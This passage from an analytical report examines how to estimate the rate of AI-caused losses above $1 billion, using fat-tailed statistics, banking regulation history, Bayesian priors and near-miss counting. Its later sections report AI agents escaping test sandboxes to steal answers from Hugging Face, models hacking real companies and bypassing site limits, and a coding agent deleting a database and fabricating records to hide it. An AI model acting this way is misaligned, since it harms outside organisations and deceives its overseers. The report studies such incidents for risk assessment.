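The four-event example used invented rates. A real record of incidents would have many small losses, a few large ones and perhaps none above $1 billion. A modeler would have to estimate the rate of billion-dollar losses from the smaller ones, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how quickly the chance of a loss falls as its size grows. If it falls slowly, the distribution has a fat tail, and the same 50 incidents can be consistent with a billion-dollar loss every 7 years or every 340 years.

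### Two distributions that look alike until losses get large

Statisticians often describe losses with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The usual fat-tailed alternative is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss X exceeds x is:

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α

θ is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail exponent. When α is 1, a loss above $10 million is one-tenth as likely as a loss above $1 million, and the same ratio holds between $1 billion and $100 million. In a lognormal distribution, each tenfold increase in the loss reduces the probability by a larger factor than the one before.

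Suppose that half of all incidents cost more than $2 million and one in ten costs more than $10 million. A Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and an exponent of 1 fits both figures, and so does a lognormal distribution.

| Loss above | Chance per incident, Pareto | Chance per incident, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| $10 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| $20 million | 1 in 20 | 1 in 30 |
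| $100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,100 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2.7 million |

Among 50 incidents, the expected number of losses above $20 million is 2.5 under the Pareto distribution and 1.7 under the lognormal, a difference far too small for the modeler to choose between them. The lognormal puts 29% of losses below $1 million and the Pareto puts none there, but many loss records leave out small incidents. Yet the two estimates of the chance of a loss above $1 billion differ by a factor of almost 2,700.

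### Extrapolating from losses above a cut-off

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, has a standard method for this problem. The modeler picks a high cut-off u, sets aside every loss below it, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the remaining losses exceed it. The chance that a loss exceeds the cut-off by more than y, given that it exceeds it at all, is then:

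P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β is an amount of money, and the shape parameter ξ determines the kind of tail. According to *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), a positive ξ gives a fat tail, zero gives a thin one, and a negative ξ means that losses have a maximum. When ξ is positive, the tail exponent is 1/ξ, so a ξ of 0.5 gives an exponent of 2 and a ξ of 1 gives an exponent of 1. To get the yearly rate of losses above $1 billion, the modeler multiplies the yearly rate of losses above the cut-off by this formula, with y equal to $1 billion minus u, and this calculation is all that an exceedance-probability curve requires.

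The method rests on the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem of the 1970s. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) states that generalized Pareto distributions are the only possible non-trivial limits for the excess over a high cut-off. The theorem requires that the distribution of the largest of many independent losses, suitably rescaled, settle into a fixed shape as the number of losses grows. Most textbook distributions meet this condition. The theorem describes only the limit as the cut-off rises toward the largest possible loss, so it does not guarantee that a cut-off of $1 million or $10 million is high enough for a generalized Pareto distribution to fit well.

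Applying the theorem to data requires two more assumptions. The first is that the losses are independent, which is false when incidents share a software flaw. The second is that all the losses, including the future ones the modeler wants to predict, come from the same distribution, which a new model with new abilities can change.

The lognormal losses in the table show how far off a careful extrapolation can be. They meet the theorem's condition, with a shape of zero in the limit, but they approach that limit very slowly. The chance of exceeding a given loss falls as if the tail exponent were 1.4 around $10 million, and the apparent exponent reaches 4.1 only near $1 billion. A modeler who measured the slope perfectly at $10 million and extended it would estimate the chance of a billion-dollar loss at 1 in 6,200 per incident, more than 400 times too high.

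The cut-off therefore has to be high enough to exclude ordinary losses, which may follow a different pattern, but low enough to leave sufficient data. Chen and Wang describe the Hill estimator, the most common way to estimate the exponent. It divides each loss above the cut-off by the cut-off, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes one over the result. They mention a rough rule of using the largest 1% to 5% of losses, and look for a range of cut-offs over which the estimate barely changes. Such a range exists for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, at an exponent of about 0.85, but not for some other data sets. Even at 5%, a modeler who wants 50 losses in the tail needs a record of at least 1,000 incidents.

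### How much the exponent matters

Suppose that AI models cause 20 incidents a year that cost more than $1 million each, and that losses above that amount exactly follow a Pareto distribution. The yearly rate of losses above $1 billion is then 20 × (1/1,000)^α.

| Tail exponent | Losses above $1 billion per year | Return period | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0006 | about 1,600 years | 0.06% |
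| 1.0 | 0.02 | 50 years | 2.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | about 6 years | 14.7% |

The modeler has to estimate the exponent from the recorded losses. With n losses above the cut-off, the standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of n. After two and a half years the record contains 50 losses. If the estimated exponent is 1.0, the standard error is 0.14 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 1.28. A billion-dollar loss occurs about once in 7 years at the lower end and about once in 340 years at the upper end, a 46-fold difference in frequency. The annual chance of such a loss falls from 12.7% to 0.3% across the interval, and a court could easily call the first risk "material" but not the second.

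Uncertainty about how often incidents occur matters much less than uncertainty about the exponent. A count of 50 incidents above $1 million gives their rate to within about 28% either way. But the estimate then extrapolates to losses a thousand times larger, so a small error in the exponent becomes a large error in the estimated rate of those losses.

To narrow the 46-fold range to twofold, the modeler would need about 1,500 losses, which would take 76 years to collect at 20 a year. With only 50 losses, all above $100 million, the same interval for the exponent would give a 3.6-fold range, because $1 billion is just ten times the cut-off. But if the exponent is 1, losses that large happen once in five years, so recording 50 of them would take 250 years.

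The errors don't cancel out, either. If the modeler averages the rates over the bell curve of possible exponents around 1.0, the return period falls from 50 years to 31, because the low exponents raise the rate by more than the high ones reduce it. These figures all assume that losses follow a Pareto distribution, so the 46-fold range doesn't include the chance that the true distribution is lognormal.

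### What exponents do real losses have?

Records of AI losses are still short, so the most useful evidence comes from older kinds of disaster. Low exponents are quite common among the estimates Chen and Wang collect from many fields.

| Kind of loss | Tail exponent | How much rarer a loss ten times as large is |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 | 4 to 32 times |
| Bank losses from fraud, errors and failed systems | 0.7 to 1.2 | 5 to 16 times |
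| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | 4 to 5 times |
| Detected fraud in companies | 0.65 | 4.5 times |
| Cyber losses in dollars | 0.6 to 0.7 | 4 to 5 times |

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) supports the same conclusion. It applies the Hill estimator to money lost in cyber incidents from 2008 to 2020 and finds exponents mostly below 1, regardless of business sector or type of risk. With an exponent between 0.6 and 0.7, the invented case above would produce a billion-dollar loss every three to six years. Such estimates may be somewhat low, though. If newspapers always report a $500 million loss but often miss a $5 million one, the record will contain too high a share of large losses and the tail will look fatter than it is.

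The newest evidence measures events by their number of victims rather than in dollars, because insurance limits and deductibles hide the full cost of a claim. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into one-off losses and losses that belonged to a wider event. They found more than 150 events with at least two victims, linked to over 5,000 claims. They ranked events by the number of organizations that claimed, adjusted for how many claims the data included from each year. The estimated tail exponent was 0.74, so an event with ten times as many victims is about 5.5 times as rare.

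Converting this exponent into one for dollars requires knowing how cost grows with the number of victims. If cost grows in proportion, the exponent stays at 0.74. If ten times as many victims cost only six times as much, it rises to 0.95. Cost seems to be only loosely related to the number of victims. Of the four events in the data that had cost roughly $1 billion or more, three ranked at the top by number of victims, but the attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, ranked seventh.

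Henderson and colleagues also tried a lognormal distribution, which fit their data slightly better than the Pareto, but the difference was not statistically significant. They kept the Pareto because they were interested in the worst case. The largest event in their data is the 2023 breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit, and extrapolating from the Pareto, they expect an event 100 times that size about once every 206 years. They value such an event at up to $200 billion and describe it as a loss the insurance market could bear. But when they repeated the calculation on 10,000 resampled versions of the data, the estimated time between such events had a standard deviation of 621 years, three times the estimate itself.

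They also compared their fit with an earlier catalogue of cyber catastrophes. The fit gives an event ten times the size of MOVEit about every 28 years, but the catalogue contains nine of that size since 1998, if MOVEit cost $1 billion. They explain the difference by noting that 82% of the catalogue's losses came between 1998 and 2004. That is reasonable, but it means that the distribution changed greatly within a few years, and the method assumes that such changes will not happen.

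Some older work fits curves to counts of records, and those exponents can't be used for money because a stolen database can contain a hundred million records that each cost its owner very little. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) reports an exponent of 0.19 for 9,015 entries in a Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list of data breaches, which mainly tracks how many records each breach exposed. Using 0.19 in the invented case would predict billion-dollar losses more than five times a year.

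There are arguments that AI losses have a fat tail, but no one has measured its exponent. Trout and colleagues warn that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed because the worst incidents are getting more serious even as incidents become rarer relative to use. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a possible mechanism in which an AI system stays safe until some quantity, such as its computing resources or the intensity of attacks on it, passes a critical point. The loss then jumps and keeps growing as a power of the distance past that point. This can produce a Pareto-like tail, but only if the quantity itself takes extreme values often enough, and Perrier concedes that other kinds of tail are possible. The model uses no data, so it can't provide a number for the calculation.

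### When the average loss is infinite

A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite average. With an exponent of 1 and a minimum of $1 million, losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute $2.3 million to the average. Losses between $10 million and $100 million are a tenth as common and ten times as large, so they contribute another $2.3 million. Every further tenfold band adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. With an exponent of 0.7, each band contributes about twice as much as the one before.

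Even a simple calculation can produce a distribution with an infinite average. Chen and Wang point out that if you pick a number at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and divide 1 by it, the result has an infinite average. Multiplying that result by $1 million gives exactly the Pareto losses in the first table. Any actual list of such losses has a finite average, but that average never settles on a stable value as new losses are added. It drifts for years and then jumps when one new loss is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

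If the average annual loss is infinite, an insurer cannot base a premium on it, and tail value at risk is infinite too. The chance of losses exceeding $1 billion is still well defined, which is another reason to prefer it for a law with a fixed threshold.

Infinite averages also undermine pooling, the basic idea of insurance. Suppose ten insurers each face one Pareto loss a year and agree to split the total equally. Each insurer pays more than $1 billion only if the total exceeds $10 billion, and with fat tails, this is nearly always due to a single loss above $10 billion. If the exponent is 1.5, a loss that large is 32 times as rare as one above $1 billion. The pool has ten chances of such a loss, so each insurer's risk of paying more than $1 billion falls to about a third of what it was alone. If the exponent is 0.7, a loss above $10 billion is only 5 times as rare, so joining the pool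 doubles each insurer's risk.

*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves a stronger result. For independent Pareto losses with an infinite average, a share in a pool is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given sum. An insurer that prefers to lose less money is therefore better off keeping a single loss than joining the pool, whatever its attitude to risk. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes later work that extends the result to losses with different distributions.

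Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009), in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, model insurers that face heavy-tailed losses and can lose no more than their own capital. These insurers may refuse to cover a catastrophe or to share it through reinsurance, even though the market as a whole has enough capital to spread the risk fully. A central agency may then have to coordinate them. In their later model, in *Diversification disasters* (2011), each firm gains by spreading its risks, but the firms end up holding similar portfolios that can all fail together, so society may do better with less sharing.

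### What happened when regulators asked banks for a 1,000-year loss

Bank regulators have already tried to base rules on estimates of this kind. Under the international rules known as Basel II, a bank could use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against operational risk, which is the risk of loss from problems such as fraud, processing errors, lawsuits, hacking and software failures. The rules, preserved in the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), required the model to meet a standard comparable to a 99.9% confidence level over one year. That means estimating a loss so large that it has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded in a given year. The bank needed at least five years of data on its own losses, or three when it first adopted the approach.

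Many banks used the loss distribution approach. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) explains that they estimated the frequency and severity of losses separately, combined them into a distribution of the yearly total, and read off the 99.9th percentile. Unlike hurricane modelers, they had only loss records and expert opinion for estimating severity.

The rules stated that a 99.9% estimate based mainly on loss data could be unreliable for a business line with a heavy tail and few recorded losses, and they allowed expert scenarios to play a larger part there. Banks therefore relied most on judgment in the part of the distribution that determined the estimate. Such business lines were not unusual. Chen and Wang cite an analysis of the Basel Committee's own data in which six of eight business lines had exponents below 1, although only two were clearly below it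 statistically.

*Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) raised the problem of diversification early on. The rules required banks to add up the figures for their different operational risks unless they could justify their own estimates of how the risks moved together. Adding looks cautious, but it gives too low a total when the exponent is 0.7, because the 99.9% loss for two identical, independent business lines is then about 2.7 times the figure for one line. A state agency that added up 1,000-year losses from ten AI developers with the same exponent would get ten times a single developer's figure, when the correct multiple is about 27. Adding the developers' tail values at risk, which gives a safe upper limit when averages are finite, would give infinity.

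In March 2016 the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed abolishing banks' internal models. The committee had reviewed banks' practices and found that the models' complexity and the wide range of modeling choices had made capital figures more variable and hard to compare, and had eroded confidence in them. In its press release, the committee added that some banks had ended up with too little capital. It did not name fat tails as the cause, but one would expect inconsistent results when equally defensible choices of cut-off and distribution can change an estimate many times over. A bank also has a reason to prefer lower estimates if it must hold capital in proportion to them.

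The replacement is a fixed formula that combines a measure of the bank's business taken from its accounts with its losses, normally from the past ten years. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) tested the formula on hypothetical and realistic cases while it was still a proposal. They found that it responded poorly to changes in a bank's risks, and that its results generally varied more from bank to bank than those of models fitted to loss data. The committee replaced an estimate of each bank's tail with a figure that regulators could check, but the new figure isn't obviously more accurate.

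AI developers would start with less loss data than the banks had. Banks had to record every loss above a low limit, such as €10,000, in standard categories, and they knew the amounts because they bore most of these losses themselves. When an AI model contributes to a loss, someone else usually bears it, and the developer may never learn how large it was.

### Do real-world limits keep losses below $1 billion?

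No loss can be infinite, because the world contains a finite amount of property. Chen and Wang accept this but still defend models with an infinite average loss, because they often fit the data better and cutting off the tail can give misleading results. If losses are capped, the average can depend heavily on the cap. With a minimum loss of $1 million and an exponent of 0.7, raising the cap from $100 billion to $1 trillion raises the average loss from $103 million to $208 million. Ibragimov and Walden show in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* that diversification can increase risk even when losses are capped, if the cap is high enough.

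A cap on losses hardly changes the chance of crossing the $1 billion legal threshold if the cap is far above it. In the Pareto case with an exponent of 1, ruling out every loss above $10 billion lowers the chance that an incident costs more than $1 billion by only 10%, and ruling out every loss above $2 billion halves it. The chance falls to zero only if the cap is at or below $1 billion.

The value exposed to a failure can provide such a cap for a narrow product. If an AI agent can move money only from accounts holding $200 million in total, it cannot steal $1 billion. A general-purpose model that anyone can point at any target has no comparable limit. An attack through shared software that reaches 10,000 organizations would cause $1 billion in losses if it cost each of them $100,000. Economic losses of about $1 billion from a single cyber event are already fairly ordinary, since the four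 largest events in the data of Henderson and colleagues all occurred within five years. Henderson and colleagues put the costliest, the faulty 2024 update from the security firm CrowdStrike, at $1.7 billion, while Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions for the United States alone. Both figures are above the threshold.

Defenders can also stop an attack before it reaches everything. Henderson and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. As the news got out, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers. Reactions like this are a good reason to think that a Pareto curve overstates the largest losses.

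Losses can also have a fat tail when damage grows exponentially until defenders stop the attack at an unpredictable time. Suppose an attack has done $1 million of damage when someone notices it, the damage doubles every hour, and defenders have a 50% chance of stopping the attack each hour. The damage reaches $1 billion after about ten hours, and the attack has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting that long. The chance of reaching a given loss halves each time that loss doubles, which is a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1. In general, if damage grows at a rate g and defenders stop attacks at a rate h, the tail exponent is h/g. If defenders have only a 38% chance of stopping the attack each hour, the exponent drops to 0.7. Real attacks slow down as they run out of targets, but the growth has to last for only ten doublings to reach the threshold.

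A guarantee that somebody could cut off the model within nine hours would cap the damage in this example at $512 million. The guarantee would have to hold even in the worst case, including if the model is running on computers its developer doesn't control. The cap also depends on how fast the damage grows. If it doubled every half hour, the same deadline would allow losses of up to $262 billion.

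The legal definition of property also partly limits which losses count. In the earlier cloud-company example, property damage in the narrow sense was a quarter of the economic loss. If that were typical, an incident would have to cost society $4 billion to cross the threshold, and with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, incidents that large are 2.6 to 4 times as rare as those that cost $1 billion. Switching off computers widens the gap between economic loss and property damage, because it protects data and equipment but causes lost sales, which the narrow reading excludes.

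## What can be inferred from the AI losses recorded so far?

At least one AI-related loss has passed $1 billion, but it would not count toward the threshold in SB 53. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Its insurance did not pay the whole sum, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), and the company warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

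The case doesn't fit SB 53's list of conduct, because people at Anthropic, not a model, did the copying. They downloaded the books from different sites at different times, so it is hard to call the downloads a single incident. The authors still own their copyrights, which makes it doubtful that they lost any property.

The sum is also a poor measure of damage. It came to about $3,000 per book for roughly half a million books, far more than the price of a copy, because US copyright law allows awards of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. Entering it as an ordinary loss would distort the whole curve. In the earlier example of 50 losses above $1 million, it would lower the estimated tail exponent from 1.0 to 0.89 and more than double the estimated rate of billion-dollar losses.

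Other known cases are much smaller or have no dollar estimate. Trout and colleagues report that Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature that allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They expect some wrongful-death suits against AI companies to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. They also describe a Replit coding agent that deleted a customer's database and invented about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. This was plainly property damage, but it was accidental, and they don't give its cost.

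None of these cases is a qualifying loss above $1 billion, but such a loss could have occurred without being recognized. For instance, a criminal's AI agent could have carried out a large theft, and investigators might never have learned that a model was involved.

### The break-ins of 2026

The recorded events closest to SB 53's list of conduct happened during safety tests. OpenAI (2026) describes one from July, when it was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws and had reduced their refusals. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the test answers, and took them from its production database. They also got into four accounts on other online services.

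Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI's account gives no figure for the loss. The $100 million reported in the news was the value of the computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive requested from OpenAI so that the site's users could build cyber defenses (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*).

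A court may not put a dollar figure on the losses either. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI in September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the suit seeks an order to prevent another hack and that OpenAI calls the suit without merit. A judge could grant or refuse that order without estimating the damage.

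OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests. *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had reached real organizations' systems through an internet connection that should have been closed. Two of the organizations hadn't noticed. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that Anthropic found no lasting harm, although one model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems. The list of such cases is probably incomplete, since *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) also refers to one that involved Google's Gemini.

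Whether the Hugging Face break-in fits SB 53's list is debatable. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward denies that the agent went rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." On that view, the agent may not have evaded its developer's control, but it could still have carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision, which is a separate item on the list. The companies have reported nothing that suggests damage close to $1 billion.

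### What the incident records leave out

A modeler needs each incident's cost and cause, and the amount of AI use that produced the incidents, to estimate a loss curve. Public records rarely contain any of these. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers build largely from news reports, gives only a minimum count because it includes only incidents that somebody has publicized or submitted. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to write its summaries and labels. Its entry for the July break-in, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), lists the harm as "Economic/Property" and "Reputational" but gives no dollar amount. The entry is dated the day before OpenAI came forward and names no developer.

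Court filings at least name a defendant and sometimes an amount, but the amount is what the plaintiff wants. Many suits end in private settlements, often years after the event. Trout and colleagues took their lawsuits from a George Washington University database. Of its 415 entries, 173 remained after they removed duplicates and kept only suits from 2023 to 2025 about generative or frontier AI. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a larger study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Companies that use AI rather than build it barely appear in that study. Even if all 713 incidents had reliable dollar values, the rough rule of fitting the tail to the largest 1% to 5% of losses would leave between 7 and 36.

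Insurers often don't know whether AI caused a loss they paid for. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in the insurer Allianz's annual survey, but that AI is not among the top 20 causes in claims data. Insurers record many AI losses as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, and employees who use AI tools without permission leave little trace of doing so. Allianz's head of AI claims calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but Allianz sells insurance, which gives it some interest in believing this.

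State incident reports could fill part of this gap. So far only California's reporting duty is in force, and from 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries without company names. These summaries may omit most near misses, because California treats a loss of control over a model as reportable only if somebody dies or is injured. The state also requires reports of some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may not qualify.

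Publicity also skews the record. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who argues that investors take OpenAI's stories about dangerous models as evidence that the models are powerful. If so, a developer has a reason to publicize a dramatic incident even if it cost little. A bank whose AI agent lost $80 million would have good reason not to disclose the loss.

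### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses?

Because AI use is growing quickly, a rising count of incidents doesn't show that the technology is becoming less safe. Trout and colleagues tried to measure incidents per unit of use, much as road safety statistics measure deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as banned accounts. Their usage index averages the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on frontier models, which counts double. They set each series to 1 in 2023 if figures for that year exist. By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 and the usage index was 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

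They then recalculated the ratio with one or two series left out, and it still fell in 44 of 45 versions. No single source explains the decline, but errors common to several sources could. If journalists lose interest in routine AI failures, reported incidents per use will fall even when actual ones don't. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the extra attention AI now gets. The enforcement figures include harms that the companies prevented, and these figures rise when a company looks harder for harms.

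Their only comparison within one company shows a far smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. They call their result descriptive because it rests on three yearly figures, and they note that it does not measure the size of losses.

For a law with a fixed dollar threshold, the total number of incidents matters more than the number per use, and the total nearly quadrupled in two years. Similarly, if deaths per mile fall by 80% but a country drives twenty times as far, each mile is safer but total road deaths quadruple.

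The evidence that the worst losses are growing consists mainly of examples. Trout and colleagues start with a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot made up in 2022, which cost the airline several hundred dollars, and go on to the solar company's lost contracts and the wrongful-death suits. The largest recorded loss would tend to grow as more losses were recorded, even if their distribution stayed the same. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, for example, the largest of 4,000 losses is typically four times the largest of 1,000. The jump from hundreds of dollars to tens of millions is much bigger, but the tens of millions are what a plaintiff claimed, and a few well-known cases are not a random sample. Trout and colleagues argue more persuasively that models can now do more damage when they fail, because they can find and exploit software flaws by themselves.

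### What four clear years can prove

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the relevant record is about four years long. Suppose that it contains no qualifying loss above $1 billion. If such losses arrive independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is exp(−λn). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

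By the statistical rule of three, four years without a loss above the threshold give an upper bound of 0.75 such losses a year, or a 53% chance of at least one in any given year. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 years without such a loss.

The bound excludes only rates so high that a clean record would have been surprising, so it is not a best guess at the rate. The earlier invented examples gave rates of 0.0022 and 0.02 a year. Four clean years have a 99% chance at the first rate and a 92% chance at the second, so the record hardly helps to choose between them, even though the second rate is about nine times the first.

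Counting each developer separately doesn't lower the bound on the overall rate of losses above the threshold. Ten developers that have each gone four years without such a loss have 40 loss-free developer-years between them. That lowers the bound to 0.075 a year per developer, but the bound for all ten together is still 0.75 a year.

If investigators later found that one qualifying loss had occurred, the upper bound would rise to 4.7/n, or about 1.2 events a year. The natural estimate would be one event in four years, but the ordinary two-sided 95% interval would run from about one event in 160 years to 1.4 events a year.

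### The choice of prior

A Bayesian analysis can give a best estimate as well as a bound, because it starts with a prior, a distribution of how likely each possible rate seemed before anyone looked at the record. The most convenient prior for event rates is a gamma distribution, which acts like having already observed *a* events in *b* years. After *k* recorded events in *n* years, the mean estimate of the rate is (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *n*).

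| Prior | Average rate before | Average after four clear years | 95% upper bound after four clear years | Average if one event had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: every rate equally likely | undefined | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Jeffreys, a standard "uninformative" choice | undefined | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Worried: like one event in 2 years | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Skeptical: like one event in 100 years | 0.01 | 0.0096 | 0.029 | 0.019 |

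After the same four years, the flat prior gives an average rate 26 times as high as the skeptical one. Even the two priors that are supposed to add no information give estimates that differ by a factor of two. The skeptical estimate has barely changed, from 0.01 to 0.0096.

A single event would double the skeptic's estimate. It should also make the skeptic doubt the prior, under which any such event had only about a 4% chance of occurring in four years. A developer who reported a rate of 1% a year, "updated on four years of experience", would in effect be reporting the prior. The prior therefore needs support from outside the AI record, perhaps from the history of large cyberattacks.

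### The rate keeps changing

These calculations give 2023 and 2026 equal weight as evidence about 2027. If the rate of billion-dollar losses instead doubles every year, roughly as the incident index did, the four years provide only as much evidence as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875 years at the latest year's rate. The upper bound on the rate then rises from 0.75 to 1.6 losses a year for the latest year, and to 3.2 for the next year. If the rate had grown as fast as AI use, about 4.5-fold a year, the bound for the next year would exceed ten.

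New AI abilities can suddenly make much of the loss record irrelevant. In April 2026, Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The years before that release give little evidence about models of this kind. If the count starts in April, there are only about eight months without a qualifying loss, and the upper bound on the rate is 4.5 losses a year.

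Safeguards may lower the rate of break-ins. After the July incidents, Anthropic suspended every cyber test that might reach the public internet, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype involved in its incident. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, and it cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The rate before these changes is probably too high for later tests, but nobody can say by how much. It is also an unreliable guide to models in public use, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters used in its released models. Its test resembled a fire underwriter's estimate of maximum foreseeable loss, which assumes that the sprinklers are off.

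### Near misses as evidence

When accidents are too rare to count, analysts can count events that progressed partway toward one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979. For each serious fault at a reactor, it identifies the safety systems that could still have prevented core damage and calculates the chance that those would have failed too. Suppose a relief valve sticks open. If the emergency cooling fails once in 100 times, and the operators then fail to recover once in ten, the chance of core damage given the stuck valve is 1 in 1,000. The commission calls a fault a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

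An analyst can estimate the accident rate even when the record contains no melted cores, by adding up these chances and dividing by the years of reactor operation. Ten such stuck valves in 1,000 reactor-years would contribute 10 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

Precursors can also show how an accident might happen. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and they found the problem in time. Much the same sequence of events partly melted the core at Three Mile Island 18 months later.

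Nuclear power also gives some reason to think that estimates from thin data can be roughly right. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the period estimated one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. However, reactors changed slowly, so a reactor in its tenth year was still largely the same machine the insurers had first covered.

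The break-ins of July 2026 are obvious candidates for precursors. Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, with a 95% interval from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. Public databases lack the denominator needed to calculate such a rate. But only tests with an open internet connection could have produced a break-in. If one test in ten had such a connection, the rate among those tests would be ten times as high. The count also depends on which companies look, since Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI had disclosed one. If ten more companies searched their logs, the number of known precursors might rise without any change in the risk.

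A shared reporting system would make such counts more comparable. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymized database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modeled on the one NASA runs for aviation, along with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. Reports of near misses would be most useful if companies also stated how many tests or uses they had checked.

The harder step is to estimate how likely each near miss was to become a catastrophe. Suppose an analyst estimates that the Hugging Face break-in had a 1 in 200 chance of causing a qualifying loss above $1 billion, and that each of Anthropic's three incidents had a 1 in 5,000 chance. If these were the only precursors in 2026, the total for the year would be 0.0056, or about 0.56%, which is far more useful than an upper bound of 0.75. But the total would be about 5% if the chance for Hugging Face were 1 in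 20, and 0.11% if it were 1 in 2,000.

Nuclear analysts estimate failure probabilities from years of test and maintenance records for pumps, valves and generators. Nobody has similar records for the barriers that remained at Hugging Face, such as its backups, the limits on the stolen credentials and the speed of its security team. The outcome also depended on what the models were trying to do. They were looking for test answers, which they could copy without destroying anything. An agent with the same access to the production database but a criminal's instructions might have tried to wipe it.

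## How accurate are catastrophe models for cyberattacks and software failures?

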